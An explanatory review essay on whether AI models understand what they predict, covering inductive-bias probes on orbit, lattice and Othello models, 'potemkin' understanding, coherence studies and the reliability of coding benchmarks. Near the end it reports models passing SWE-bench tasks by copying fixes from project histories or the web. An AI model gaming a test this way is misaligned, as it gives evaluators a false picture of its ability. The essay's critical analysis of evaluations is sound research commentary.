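The tester runs the same calculation on an *oracle* to find out how predictable the outputs should be. The oracle is a learner that has the true state of every input and picks the function in G that best fits each dataset. The tester groups pairs of inputs by how predictable the oracle's outputs are, averages the model's predictability within each group, and plots the model's averages against the oracle's predictability. If the model extrapolates like the oracle, the points fall on the 45-degree line. R-IB and D-IB are the special case with finitely many states, binary labels, every function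 allowed, and an h that leaves its input unchanged.

### The orbit experiment

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the bodies' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so each position became a pair of tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

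The model predicts orbits extremely well. Its R², the share of the variation in positions it accounts for, is above 0.9999 on new solar systems. Its squared error one step ahead is about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

In two dimensions, the Newtonian state consists of six numbers (relative position, relative velocity and the two masses). The researchers built 100 synthetic datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a random linear function of these numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each dataset. The results were far from the 45-degree line. The fine-tuned models often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

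A second experiment used the force between a planet and its star, which Newton's law gives as F = G·m₁m₂/r², where G is the gravitational constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force vector at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor, but an oracle given the same labels did well by looking up the two most similar labeled states.

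They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find the law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples, which they call galaxies, of 1,000 predictions each.

| Sample | Formula that best fits the transformer's predictions |
|---|---|
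| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The same search, run on the oracle's predictions, returned Newton's law for all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample.

The result shows that the transformer's predictions don't follow Newton's law. Three of the five formulas don't even contain the distance. The result is weaker evidence for five separate laws, since all the predictions came from one fine-tuned network. If that network's predictions fit no short formula, the search may return a different poor approximation each time. The second formula looks like one of these approximations. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass, and for any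 m₁ that small in solar masses, the formula is nearly constant at about 0.54. Running the search repeatedly on a single sample would show how much of the variety comes from the search.

The comparison also somewhat favors the oracle, which receives the planet's mass, m₁, directly. The transformer's sequences contain hardly any information about m₁, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit and the simulation leaves out the pull of planets on one another. To help the transformer, the researchers included two labeled points from every test system in the training data, so it could in principle work out the missing constant.

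They also tried a setting that largely removes the problem, with two bodies of similar mass circling their common center. The ratio of the masses can be calculated from the bodies' distances to the center, and the total mass from the period of the orbit. The new model still did poorly, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ. Information missing from the input can therefore explain only part of the failure.

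### Asking language models about the same orbits

Large language models have at least been trained on text about Newton's law. For each of five solar systems, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 points in time and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked for the remaining force values. The researchers told each model that it was a physics expert and described the planet and the sun, but labeled the force values only as "outcomes."

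The task is easy for anyone who recognizes that the outcomes follow an inverse-square law. The masses within a system are constant, so the outcome times the squared distance should always be the same number. In the paper's sample prompt, this product is about 0.0212 for both labeled points shown near the start. A person could then fill in all the other outcomes with a calculator, starting from a single labeled point.

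Most of the models' answers were poor, and symbolic regression didn't find Newton's law in them. All three models surely could have stated the law if asked, so they lacked the tendency to apply it to unlabeled numbers in a setting that plainly calls for it. But the experiment is small and the models date from the first half of 2025, so it is weak evidence of what a current model would do.

### Lattices and Othello

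The other experiments use two finite worlds, a lattice and Othello, and R-IB and D-IB apply directly to both. The lattice is a row of two to five positions along which something moves left, moves right or stays put. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa compares it to a frog on lily pads that calls out each jump while a listener tries to work out where it is.

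The researchers trained five kinds of network to predict the next move: a transformer, an RNN, an LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2. The RNN and LSTM are older recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a summary forward. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also carry a summary forward. The researchers ran the inductive bias probe on the trained networks and, for comparison, on untrained ones. Each cell below gives the score without pretraining, then with it.

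| Network | Lattice R-IB (5 positions) | Lattice D-IB (5 positions) | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
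| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

In the next-token test, every pretrained network's top prediction is legal 100% of the time on the lattice and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello. On lattices with two or three positions, the networks also have a good inductive bias towards the true position. This bias weakens as the number of positions increases, and the transformer is consistently the worst of the five.

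A world with five positions is still small, and a program could track the frog by adding one for each move right and subtracting one for each move left. Yet after training on 10 million tokens, the transformer's R-IB is only 0.483.

The Othello scores are harder to interpret. Pretraining raises R-IB for four of the five networks, which suggests that they learned something about which move sequences lead to the same board. The transformer's R-IB stays at about 0.70, and its D-IB falls. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the transformer learned nothing from 20 million games about treating equivalent games alike.

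### Do the scores predict useful transfer?

Pretraining still helped the transformer learn new tasks that depend on the board, so the network gained something that its R-IB and D-IB scores don't measure. In tests by Vafa and colleagues, pretraining raised accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% at predicting whether black or white has more disks, from 85.5% to 96.5% at predicting whether black has more disks in the top or the bottom half, and from 96.7% to 99.6% at predicting whether black has more along the edges.

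The paper nonetheless reports that the scores predict transfer. It combines them into a ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and gives correlations of 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960 between this ratio and accuracy on the three tasks, across the ten trained and untrained networks. The paper reports the size of these correlations but not their direction. Recalculating them from the published tables gives almost exactly the same sizes, and all three are negative. By this ratio, the networks with a stronger bias towards the board transferred worse, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

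The problem seems to be mainly the ratio. A network whose predictions are close to random has a D-IB near 1, which makes the ratio's denominator almost zero. The untrained RNN, with an R-IB of 0.228 and a D-IB of 0.990, gets a ratio of about 23, while no other network exceeds 5. Yet it is the worst network on two of the three tasks. R-IB alone does correlate with better transfer (about +0.53, +0.59 and +0.77), which supports that part of the paper's claim, though ten networks is a small sample.

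Another possible cause of the fall in D-IB is that the network learned in pretraining to expect similar answers for similar boards. This would make it better at judging who has more disks and worse at telling boards apart under random labels. The synthetic datasets label each board by coin flip, so two boards that differ by one disk are as likely to have different labels as two boards with nothing in common. Real questions about Othello are seldom like that. The paper's general framework could account for this by admitting only smooth functions, but R-IB and D-IB treat every function of the board as equally admissible.

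The amount of data also affects the scores. With 10 labeled examples, the pretrained transformer had an R-IB of 0.862 and a D-IB of 0.363, and with 500 examples it had 0.578 and 0.853. Part of this is expected, because even a learner that represents the board perfectly can't determine the label of a board that isn't in its training data. If it gives all such boards the same default answer, its D-IB will be low. The orbit experiment included an oracle that showed what a perfect learner would do with the same data. The published R-IB and D-IB scores have no such comparison, so we can't tell how far 0.624 is from the best possible score.

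### Grouping boards by their legal moves

When a network doesn't generalize by the true state, it still generalizes by something. Vafa and colleagues suggest that it groups together states that allow the same next moves. Training on next moves would encourage this, because a network that knows which moves are legal gains nothing on that task from also distinguishing two boards with the same legal moves. (It would gain something a few moves later, when the boards part.)

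Researchers took networks trained on a million games and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The predicted boards often had some squares wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true boards, so the networks had recovered enough of the board to determine the legal next moves.

They then split D-IB into two parts, one for pairs of different states with the same legal next moves and one for pairs whose legal next moves differ. If a network groups states by their legal next moves, it should have more trouble telling apart states that share them.

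| Network | Lattice, same legal moves | Lattice, different legal moves | Othello, same legal moves | Othello, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

The gap is in the predicted direction in all ten comparisons, and the paper reports that every gap is statistically significant. But the networks still distinguish between many states that have the same legal moves, so this grouping is at most a tendency.

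Similarity between states could also produce the gap. On a lattice with five positions, the three in the middle allow the same moves. Any two of those are on average 1.3 steps apart, compared with 2.3 for pairs with different legal moves. A network that merely confused neighboring positions would show the same gap. Othello boards with identical legal moves probably tend to resemble one another as well. To separate the two explanations, one could compare pairs of boards that differ on equally many squares, some pairs with the same legal moves and some with different ones.

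The networks might also not group by any single principle. The paper connects its Othello results to other researchers' evidence that such a network computes with a "bag of heuristics," a large collection of narrow rules.

### Does fine-tuning reveal a bias or overwrite it?

Applying the inductive bias probe involves fine-tuning the model, which adjusts all the weights and could destroy the knowledge the tester is looking for. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this happened to the orbit model.

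They repeated the orbit experiment with the pretrained transformer's weights frozen and trained a linear probe on its internal activations to predict the force. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force in 50 sets of solar systems unlike those in the training data. The correlation was 0.05 for a fully fine-tuned copy of the transformer, 0.65 when they fine-tuned only the last layer, and 0.45 for a linear predictor that used the raw positions. Fine-tuning changed the later layers most, and the planet's speed and distance became harder to read from those layers.

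These numbers are good evidence that the pretrained transformer contained something useful about forces, but they don't show that it contained Newton's law. Internò and colleagues also ran symbolic regression on the representation probe's predictions, and the best formula was 0.1/r² plus a leftover expression built from sines. The search also returned simpler candidates with no inverse-square term. The frozen model did badly on some real planets too, with a correlation of only about 0.4 for Venus.

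The comparison between frozen and fine-tuned models may not be even. The fine-tuning data contained only stars of one mass, while Internò and colleagues trained their representation probe on 10,000 trajectories from the varied pretraining distribution. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data for much of the damage. But narrow data can't explain the strange formulas in the 2025 paper, because Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned that model on thousands of systems with stars of many masses. The formula that Internò and colleagues give for the fine-tuned model is nearly identical to the one in the 2025 paper for the first sample.

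Fine-tuning can also add knowledge. The pretrained networks predicted a simulation of supernova explosions poorly, and Internò and colleagues found almost no trace of the internal energy in the networks' frozen activations. Yet a fully fine-tuned network predicted the internal energy with a correlation of 0.71. A good result after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge came from pretraining. The lattice and Othello experiments used untrained networks as a control for this, but the orbit results have no such control.

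How much the overwriting matters depends on what the test is for. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, which includes the way its users adapt it. If a laboratory fine-tunes all the weights and this overwrites the physics the model had learned, the laboratory gets bad predictions, as the inductive bias probe correctly indicated. But the score then measures the model and the adaptation method together, so someone who plans to freeze most of the weights needs to run the probe with those weights frozen.

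For Othello, the researchers also varied the length of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning were steadily erasing a good representation of the board, stopping early should produce much better scores. After 10 steps, the transformer had an R-IB of 0.775 and a D-IB of 0.585, and after 500 steps it had 0.714 and 0.629. Neither pair of scores suggests a network that generalizes by the board. These figures can't rule out damage in the first few steps, but they count against gradual erosion as the main explanation.

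A network can represent the right structure without using it by default. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* starts from a network that had learned to compute the full Othello board although its training covered only legal moves. The networks in the 2025 paper had the same kind of training, but when given 100 examples of a new task, they generalize only weakly by the board. Even if a network computes the board, nothing in next-move prediction trains it to base a new label on the board rather than on, say, the last move.

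### Who chooses the tasks and the world?

Results can also depend heavily on which fine-tuning task the tester picks. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, then fine-tuned it on questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Fine-tuning on angle questions let the model use the new cities to a significant extent in the other tasks, but fine-tuning the same pretrained model on distance questions let it use them only for distances. The experiment was about adding facts to a model, which the inductive bias probe doesn't measure, but it shows how misleading a single fine-tuning task can be. The probe reduces this risk somewhat by using 100 random datasets, although they all come from one family of functions that the tester chose.

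The choice of world model is more contentious. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, objects that world models are not unique. People catch balls without solving Newton's equations, and a transformer might predict orbits as Kepler did, by working out the ellipse and continuing along it. Liu also worked with Sanborn and colleagues on *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which attributes the original failure partly to splitting the coordinates into thousands of unrelated tokens and retrains the model in other ways.

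The objection is stronger than it first seems, because Kepler's and Newton's descriptions of a single planet contain nearly the same information. One can calculate the planet's position, its velocity and the mass of the star from the ellipse, the period and the planet's place on the orbit, and vice versa. Kepler's description lacks only the planet's own mass. Apart from that mass, two orbits in the same state under one description are also in the same state under the other. A test that depended only on whether states are equal, as R-IB and D-IB do, could therefore hardly distinguish the two descriptions.

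The orbit test can distinguish Newton's form of the state from Kepler's because its targets are linear functions of Newton's six numbers, which are complicated functions of an ellipse's shape and timing. So a low score could come from a model that has lost track of the state, or from one that represents it in Kepler's form and doesn't easily learn Newton's functions. The poor force predictions don't fully settle which is true either, since Kepler's geometry gives the distance to the star but not the rule that force is inversely proportional to the square of that distance.

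In the interview with MIT, Vafa answers that Newton's ideas extended to new tasks. That justifies testing for Newton's mechanics if the users want a model for physics in general, but it doesn't show that training a model only on orbits would favor Newton's version. Liu proposes training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, where continuing an ellipse fails and a model that calculates forces would have an advantage.

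## Does passing a test made for people show understanding?

Compression, distinction and the inductive bias probe all need a tester who can write down the true states of a world, which nobody has done for concepts like "slant rhyme" or "sunk cost fallacy." People usually test understanding of such concepts with exams, and developers now give language models many of the same exams, including Advanced Placement tests, medical licensing questions and math competitions. Mancoridis and colleagues, whose paper supplies the agenda's third notion of understanding, ask what must be true for a model's exam score to mean what a person's score means.

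### Why exams work on people

Exams work on people because people make mistakes in only a few familiar ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

The paper defines this formally. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that marks each string in X as valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct one. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have, and F_l is the set that language models might have. A *keystone* is a minimal set S of strings such that any interpretation in F_h that matches f\* on all of S matches f\* everywhere.

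Suppose, for example, that people misunderstand haikus in exactly three ways. The table shows which of four poems each interpretation accepts as haikus.

| Interpretation | 5-8-5, about a frog | 5-7-5, about a subway | 6-6-5, about a frog | 5-7-5, about a frog, with a comma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | no | yes | no | yes |
| Human error: lines of 5, 8 and 5 | yes | no | no | no |
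| Human error: 5-7-5, but only about nature | no | no | no | yes |
| Human error: any three lines with 17 syllables in total | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Inhuman error: 5-7-5, but never with a comma | no | yes | no | no |

The subway poem and the 6-6-5 poem form a keystone because the first exposes two of the human errors and the second exposes the third. But a model that uses the comma rule would judge both poems correctly and then wrongly reject the fourth. That model has *potemkin understanding*, and the fourth poem is a *potemkin*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades built to look like real villages.

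The argument then goes as follows:

1. People misunderstand a concept in few and structured ways.
2. An exam can therefore include questions that anyone with one of those misunderstandings would get wrong.
3. So a person who passes such an exam understands the concept.
4. A model may misunderstand the concept in ways that no person does.
5. An exam built around human misunderstandings may fail to detect these.
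6. So a model that passes may not understand the concept.

Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystones are valid tests for language models if F_l = F_h, which means that models could misunderstand a concept in exactly the ways people could. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. A keystone is valid as long as no model answers every question correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A model that counted letters instead of syllables would misunderstand haikus in a way no person does, but it would almost certainly fail the keystone. So evidence that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't isn't enough to invalidate an exam, unless it also shows that models with those misunderstandings can answer every question correctly.

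There is some evidence that models organize concepts differently from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the kinds of association that people and 21 models form with abstract concepts. The strongest models' associations had a correlation of only about 0.33 with people's, compared with about 0.91 between groups of people, and larger models weren't reliably closer. But unusual associations don't necessarily show misunderstanding, since someone can connect justice with odd things and still use the word correctly.

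The potemkin paper's definition of understanding depends only on answers, and it is all or nothing. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up stored observations and is right on 83% of a test. The other calculates d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and is right on 76%. A scientist who thinks that performance is understanding will prefer the table, while one who thinks that performance is only evidence of understanding may prefer the formula. Under the potemkin definition, neither program understands falling objects, because neither gets every case right, but a table long enough to get every case right would count as understanding them. The definition suits someone who cares about whether a model's next answer will be right, but it leaves out what the formula captures and the table lacks.

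### Defining 32 concepts and using them

To look for potemkins, the researchers chose 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They assumed that a correct definition is a keystone, since a person who can clearly define a haiku presumably understands haikus. Seven models defined all 32 concepts, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct, which is 211 out of 224. For those concepts, they then gave the models three kinds of task:

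- *Classification*: decide whether an example is an instance of the concept.
- *Generation*: write an instance that meets extra constraints, such as a theme or a required word.
- *Editing*: change an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance.

In one of the paper's examples of this failure, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled in a blank in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognized that the words didn't rhyme.

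The overall potemkin rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is the error rate doubled, so that guessing on yes-or-no questions, which is wrong half the time, scores 1. The models therefore answered 27.5% of the classification questions wrong. The other two rates are not doubled.

Doubling the error rate makes sense if a model knows some of the answers and flips a coin for the rest. It gets half of its guesses wrong, so twice the error rate is the share of questions on which it guessed. But if the model always answers without guessing and is sometimes mistaken, the undoubled rate of 27.5% is more informative. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the researchers may have wanted bigger numbers. Its corrected table halves the generation and editing rates as well,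 which makes the models look better than they were.

The results differ a good deal by subject. The table gives the share of wrong answers without doubling, averaged over the seven models from the paper's detailed results.

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

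The 71% for generating games probably reflects more than misunderstanding. A prompt might ask for a three-by-three table of payoffs with exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can gain without someone else losing) and no number used twice. A model could know what Pareto optimality is and still lose count. Each model also wrote only one response per concept, so the generation figure for any one model and subject is based on about ten responses. Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that subject.

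In the psychology questions, the model had to classify posts from Reddit's "Am I Overreacting" forum by whether the writer showed a particular bias. The correct answer was the majority label from three psychologists, so a model whose answer matched an outvoted psychologist's was marked wrong. The best evidence of misapplied concepts is therefore probably the error rates of 21% and 27% in the other two classification tasks, where the answers are less a matter of opinion. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven models trained to reason at length before answering, got about 9% of the game-theory classifications wrong.

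A single correct definition is rather weak evidence of understanding. Nobody would be sure that a student understood the quadratic formula before seeing the student use it a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated larger keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and checked whether the model then got ten further classifications right. The added requirements helped only modestly.

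The modest gain suggests that the models' errors were spread over many concepts. If the models had fully grasped some concepts and completely misunderstood others, a few practice questions would have filtered out the misunderstood ones, and later performance should have jumped. Requiring ten correct answers is also a harsh standard for a model that makes scattered errors. A model that is right 90% of the time will answer all ten correctly only 35% of the time.

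### Misconceptions, contradictions and slips

A model could fail to use a concept because it has a consistent but wrong idea of it, like the person with the 5-8-5 haikus, or because it has no consistent idea at all. To tell these apart, the researchers had nine models generate five instances and five non-instances of every concept, then asked each model in a separate conversation whether each of its own examples was an instance.

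The resulting incoherence score averages 0.22. This score is also doubled, so the models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases on average. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% and about 31% of cases, while none of the other seven models exceeded 10%. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with its own examples 52% of the time, slightly more often than random guessing would. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, contradicted itself in about 1.5% of all cases.

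The paper concludes that potemkins come from incoherence as well as from incorrect understanding. That fits GPT-4o well, but it fits Qwen2-VL less well because that model had the highest error rate in classification and generation yet contradicted itself only 6.5% of the time. A model can also be consistently wrong, so a low rate of self-contradiction shows only consistency.

The last procedure is automated and doesn't depend on definitions. It starts with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When a model gets a question right, it writes five related questions, answers them, then grades its own answers in a separate conversation. The model also rewrites answers to contain a subtle error and grades those versions, which catches models that approve everything. Every verdict that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. The overall rate was 0.62, which is again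 doubled, so 31% of the verdicts differed from the expected ones.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound. Wrong answers that a model approves go uncounted, so the true rate should be higher. A model that rejects its own answer has misunderstood something, either when it answered, if the answer was wrong, or when it graded, if the answer was right. In one example, Claude asks how two people are related if the grandfather of one person's father and the grandfather of the other person's mother were brothers. It correctly answers "third cousins" and then rejects that answer.

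This reasoning gives a lower bound on how often something went wrong, but that is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every mistake is a misunderstanding. People who know exactly what a second cousin is still sometimes lose track of a generation. The framework cannot represent such slips because it treats a test-taker as a function that gives each string the same verdict every time.

Mistakes also add up across the steps. If a model answered 19% of its questions wrongly and graded 19% of its answers wrongly, at random, it would reject an ordinary answer about 31% of the time. The grading instructions may lead to more rejections, because they require the model to accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, is completely correct. The argument for a lower bound also covers only answers that the model rejects. When a model approves an answer that was supposed to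 contain a planted error, it may have overlooked a detail, or it may have failed to plant the error.

Strict grading might also explain a pattern that puzzled the critic on LessWrong. The reasoning models were among the most coherent on their own examples, but o3-mini had an automated potemkin rate of 0.66, and DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 0.50, compared with 0.38 for the older-style DeepSeek-V3. A model that reasons longer has more chances to find a small fault in an answer that is essentially right. Nobody has tested this explanation, which would require reading the rejected answers.

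An error caused by a misconception should persist when the question is reworded, while a slip should appear only some of the time. *Latent Coherence* (2026) uses this difference to separate persistent incoherence from noise in models' probability judgments. It asks a model for the probability of an event directly, and then for the probabilities needed to calculate it: how likely some condition is, and how likely the event is with and without that condition. For the open-weight model GLM, the discrepancies between the direct and calculated probabilities scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove most of them. For other models, much of the discrepancy on particular questions persisted across wordings. In every model, larger discrepancies went with larger errors, which is a good reason to care about consistency even when the cause of the inconsistency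 is unknown.

A model's answers can also vary harmlessly. If a question is ambiguous, or the model has no preference between two acceptable answers, it may alternate between them without contradicting anything it understands. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) therefore groups repeated answers by whether they are actually incompatible. It concludes that incoherence is most obvious in models fine-tuned on narrow data, and that some of the incoherence other researchers report in ordinary frontier models may be ambiguity or indifference.

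### How would people do?

No people took the potemkin benchmark. This matters more than it would for most benchmarks, because calling a question a keystone is a claim about people. If students who can define a Nash equilibrium regularly fail to find one in a table of payoffs, then asking for the definition isn't a keystone, and models that do the same are failing in a way people also fail.

The critique on LessWrong points out that students memorize definitions and standard problems to pass exams, and that plenty of people can recite a definition without being able to produce an example. Its author guesses that people would have a lower error rate than the models, which seems plausible. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the worry that their tasks are too hard by giving examples of model mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Because they chose the examples to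 make this point, the examples show that such mistakes happen, but not what share of all the models' mistakes they make up.

People who study human learning already make allowances for uneven performance. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) uses a theory from education in which mastering a question should entail mastering its prerequisites, so someone who can do 3 × 3 should be able to do 3 + 3. According to the paper, when human learners break this pattern, they may have made a lucky guess on the hard question or slipped on the easy one, or the prerequisite may actually have been harder. The paper treats a model that fails at 3 + 3 and succeeds at 3 × 3 as more likely to be relying on memorization. That may well be right, but a fair comparison would make the same allowances for models as for people.

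The missing experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could ask people to define the 32 concepts without notes, then give those who define a concept correctly the same tasks for that concept. I expect people would do well at recognizing slant rhymes and considerably worse at composing a Shakespearean sonnet in correct iambic pentameter, since many people who can define a sonnet have never tried to write one.

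The existing results would be useful to a designer whatever that experiment found. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time, so a correct definition hardly distinguished one model or concept from another. Even after defining a concept correctly, they got more than a quarter of yes-or-no questions wrong. Models learn from enormous amounts of text that repeatedly define famous concepts, so it makes sense that reciting a definition is weaker evidence of understanding for them, as it would be for a student with the textbook open.

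### What newer models do

The potemkin rates come from tests of models from early 2025 or before, and there seems to be no published rerun of the benchmark on newer ones. Work from 2026 tests for similar gaps between stating something and using it, with mixed results.

The closest counterpart is *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), in which models work out the rules of an invented physical world, rewrite them in a form they can use, and then apply them. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of its five runs, GPT-5.5 passed two, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed one. Both of Claude's failures look like potemkins in the original sense, because it stated a rule correctly and then dropped or distorted it in the rewriting. GPT-5.5 completed the rewriting stage in every run with listed results and failed later, while Gemini usually went wrong while working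 out the rules, which is ordinary misunderstanding. With only five runs per model, the ranking means little, but the failures show that the gap hadn't disappeared by mid-2026.

The measured gap depends heavily on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognize what a character in a story knows or believes with how well they use that to predict or judge the character's behavior. On the SimpleToM test, the gaps ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. A Llama model recognized the mental state 99.4% of the time but got only 27.5% of the applied questions right. On OpenToM, another test of the same ability, the gaps ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points, and on a third test, a Qwen model did better at one of the applied tasks than at recognizing mental states. Further training or prompting closed part of the gap, though the paper cautions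 that this doesn't prove the models already had the knowledge.

Average scores can hide such gaps as well. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) has models play a game in which competing firms choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy roughly 30% of the time and almost never carried it out. In one condition, the newer GPT-5-mini described it 25.9% of the time and carried it out equally often, and the paper reports that the gap closed there. But its table lists a gap of 14.8% for that condition. That number makes sense if it counts the cases in which the model described the right strategy and didn't follow it. The averages would then be equal only because GPT-5-mini played the right strategy without having described it in about as many cases.

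There are signs that models have become more consistent. In *Latent Coherence*, the direct probabilities given by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the values implied by their own components by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. These results aren't directly comparable with the incoherence scores from 2025, because judging probabilities is a different task from working with haikus and the scores use another scale. But it would be surprising if models this consistent still disagreed with a third of their own examples, as GPT-4o did.

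### When the test is wrong

A score can also mislead for reasons unrelated to how models understand concepts, such as an error in the answer key. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes SWE-bench as one of the most popular tests of software engineering. The model is given a code repository and a description of a problem and has to write a patch, and automated tests then check whether the patch works. The Verified version consists of 500 problems that people checked in 2024.

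In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. It audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject working solutions. These make up about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that always wrote correct code might have scored no more than about 84%, which is close to what the best models already scored.

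The audit also found that models had trained on some of the problems and their solutions, which makes them look better than they are. Faulty tests make them look worse, and the total score combines the two effects in unknown proportions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but by July it had withdrawn that recommendation too. Scores on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If broken tasks were always impossible, no model could score above roughly 70%. So either models can pass many of the broken tasks by luck, or they were getting the required details from somewhere other than the problem description.

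*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post by someone who independently audited the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15% to 24%. It gives the example of tasks whose tests require the exact class names that the original programmers chose, which a model could only guess or remember.

Some models passed a test by looking up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because models copied solutions from the projects' histories of past changes. According to a company blog by Hyrax (2026), the software company Cursor found that in 63% of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project history or the web. After Cursor blocked both, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That drop is much smaller than the share of copied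 answers, so Claude could apparently solve most of those tasks without copying. If these secondhand figures are right, Claude largely had the ability being tested, but the copying made its original score poor evidence of that.

### One model, several scores

Even a sound test measures a model together with its *harness*, the program that gives it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games that people can solve without training. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

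Both scores are accurate. ARC Prize treats the lower one as the fair comparison between companies, because every model gets the same harness. Someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's context features may care more about the higher one. Chen and colleagues recommend asking "Does S understand T?" with the system S fully specified, and they distinguish a trained model from the same model with access to tools and other resources. The two ARC scores belong to two such systems and differ by 37 points, which a headline omits if it reports only one of them as the score of "GPT-6 Astra".

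When a score doesn't show why a model failed, reading the record of what the model did can help. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' recorded reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

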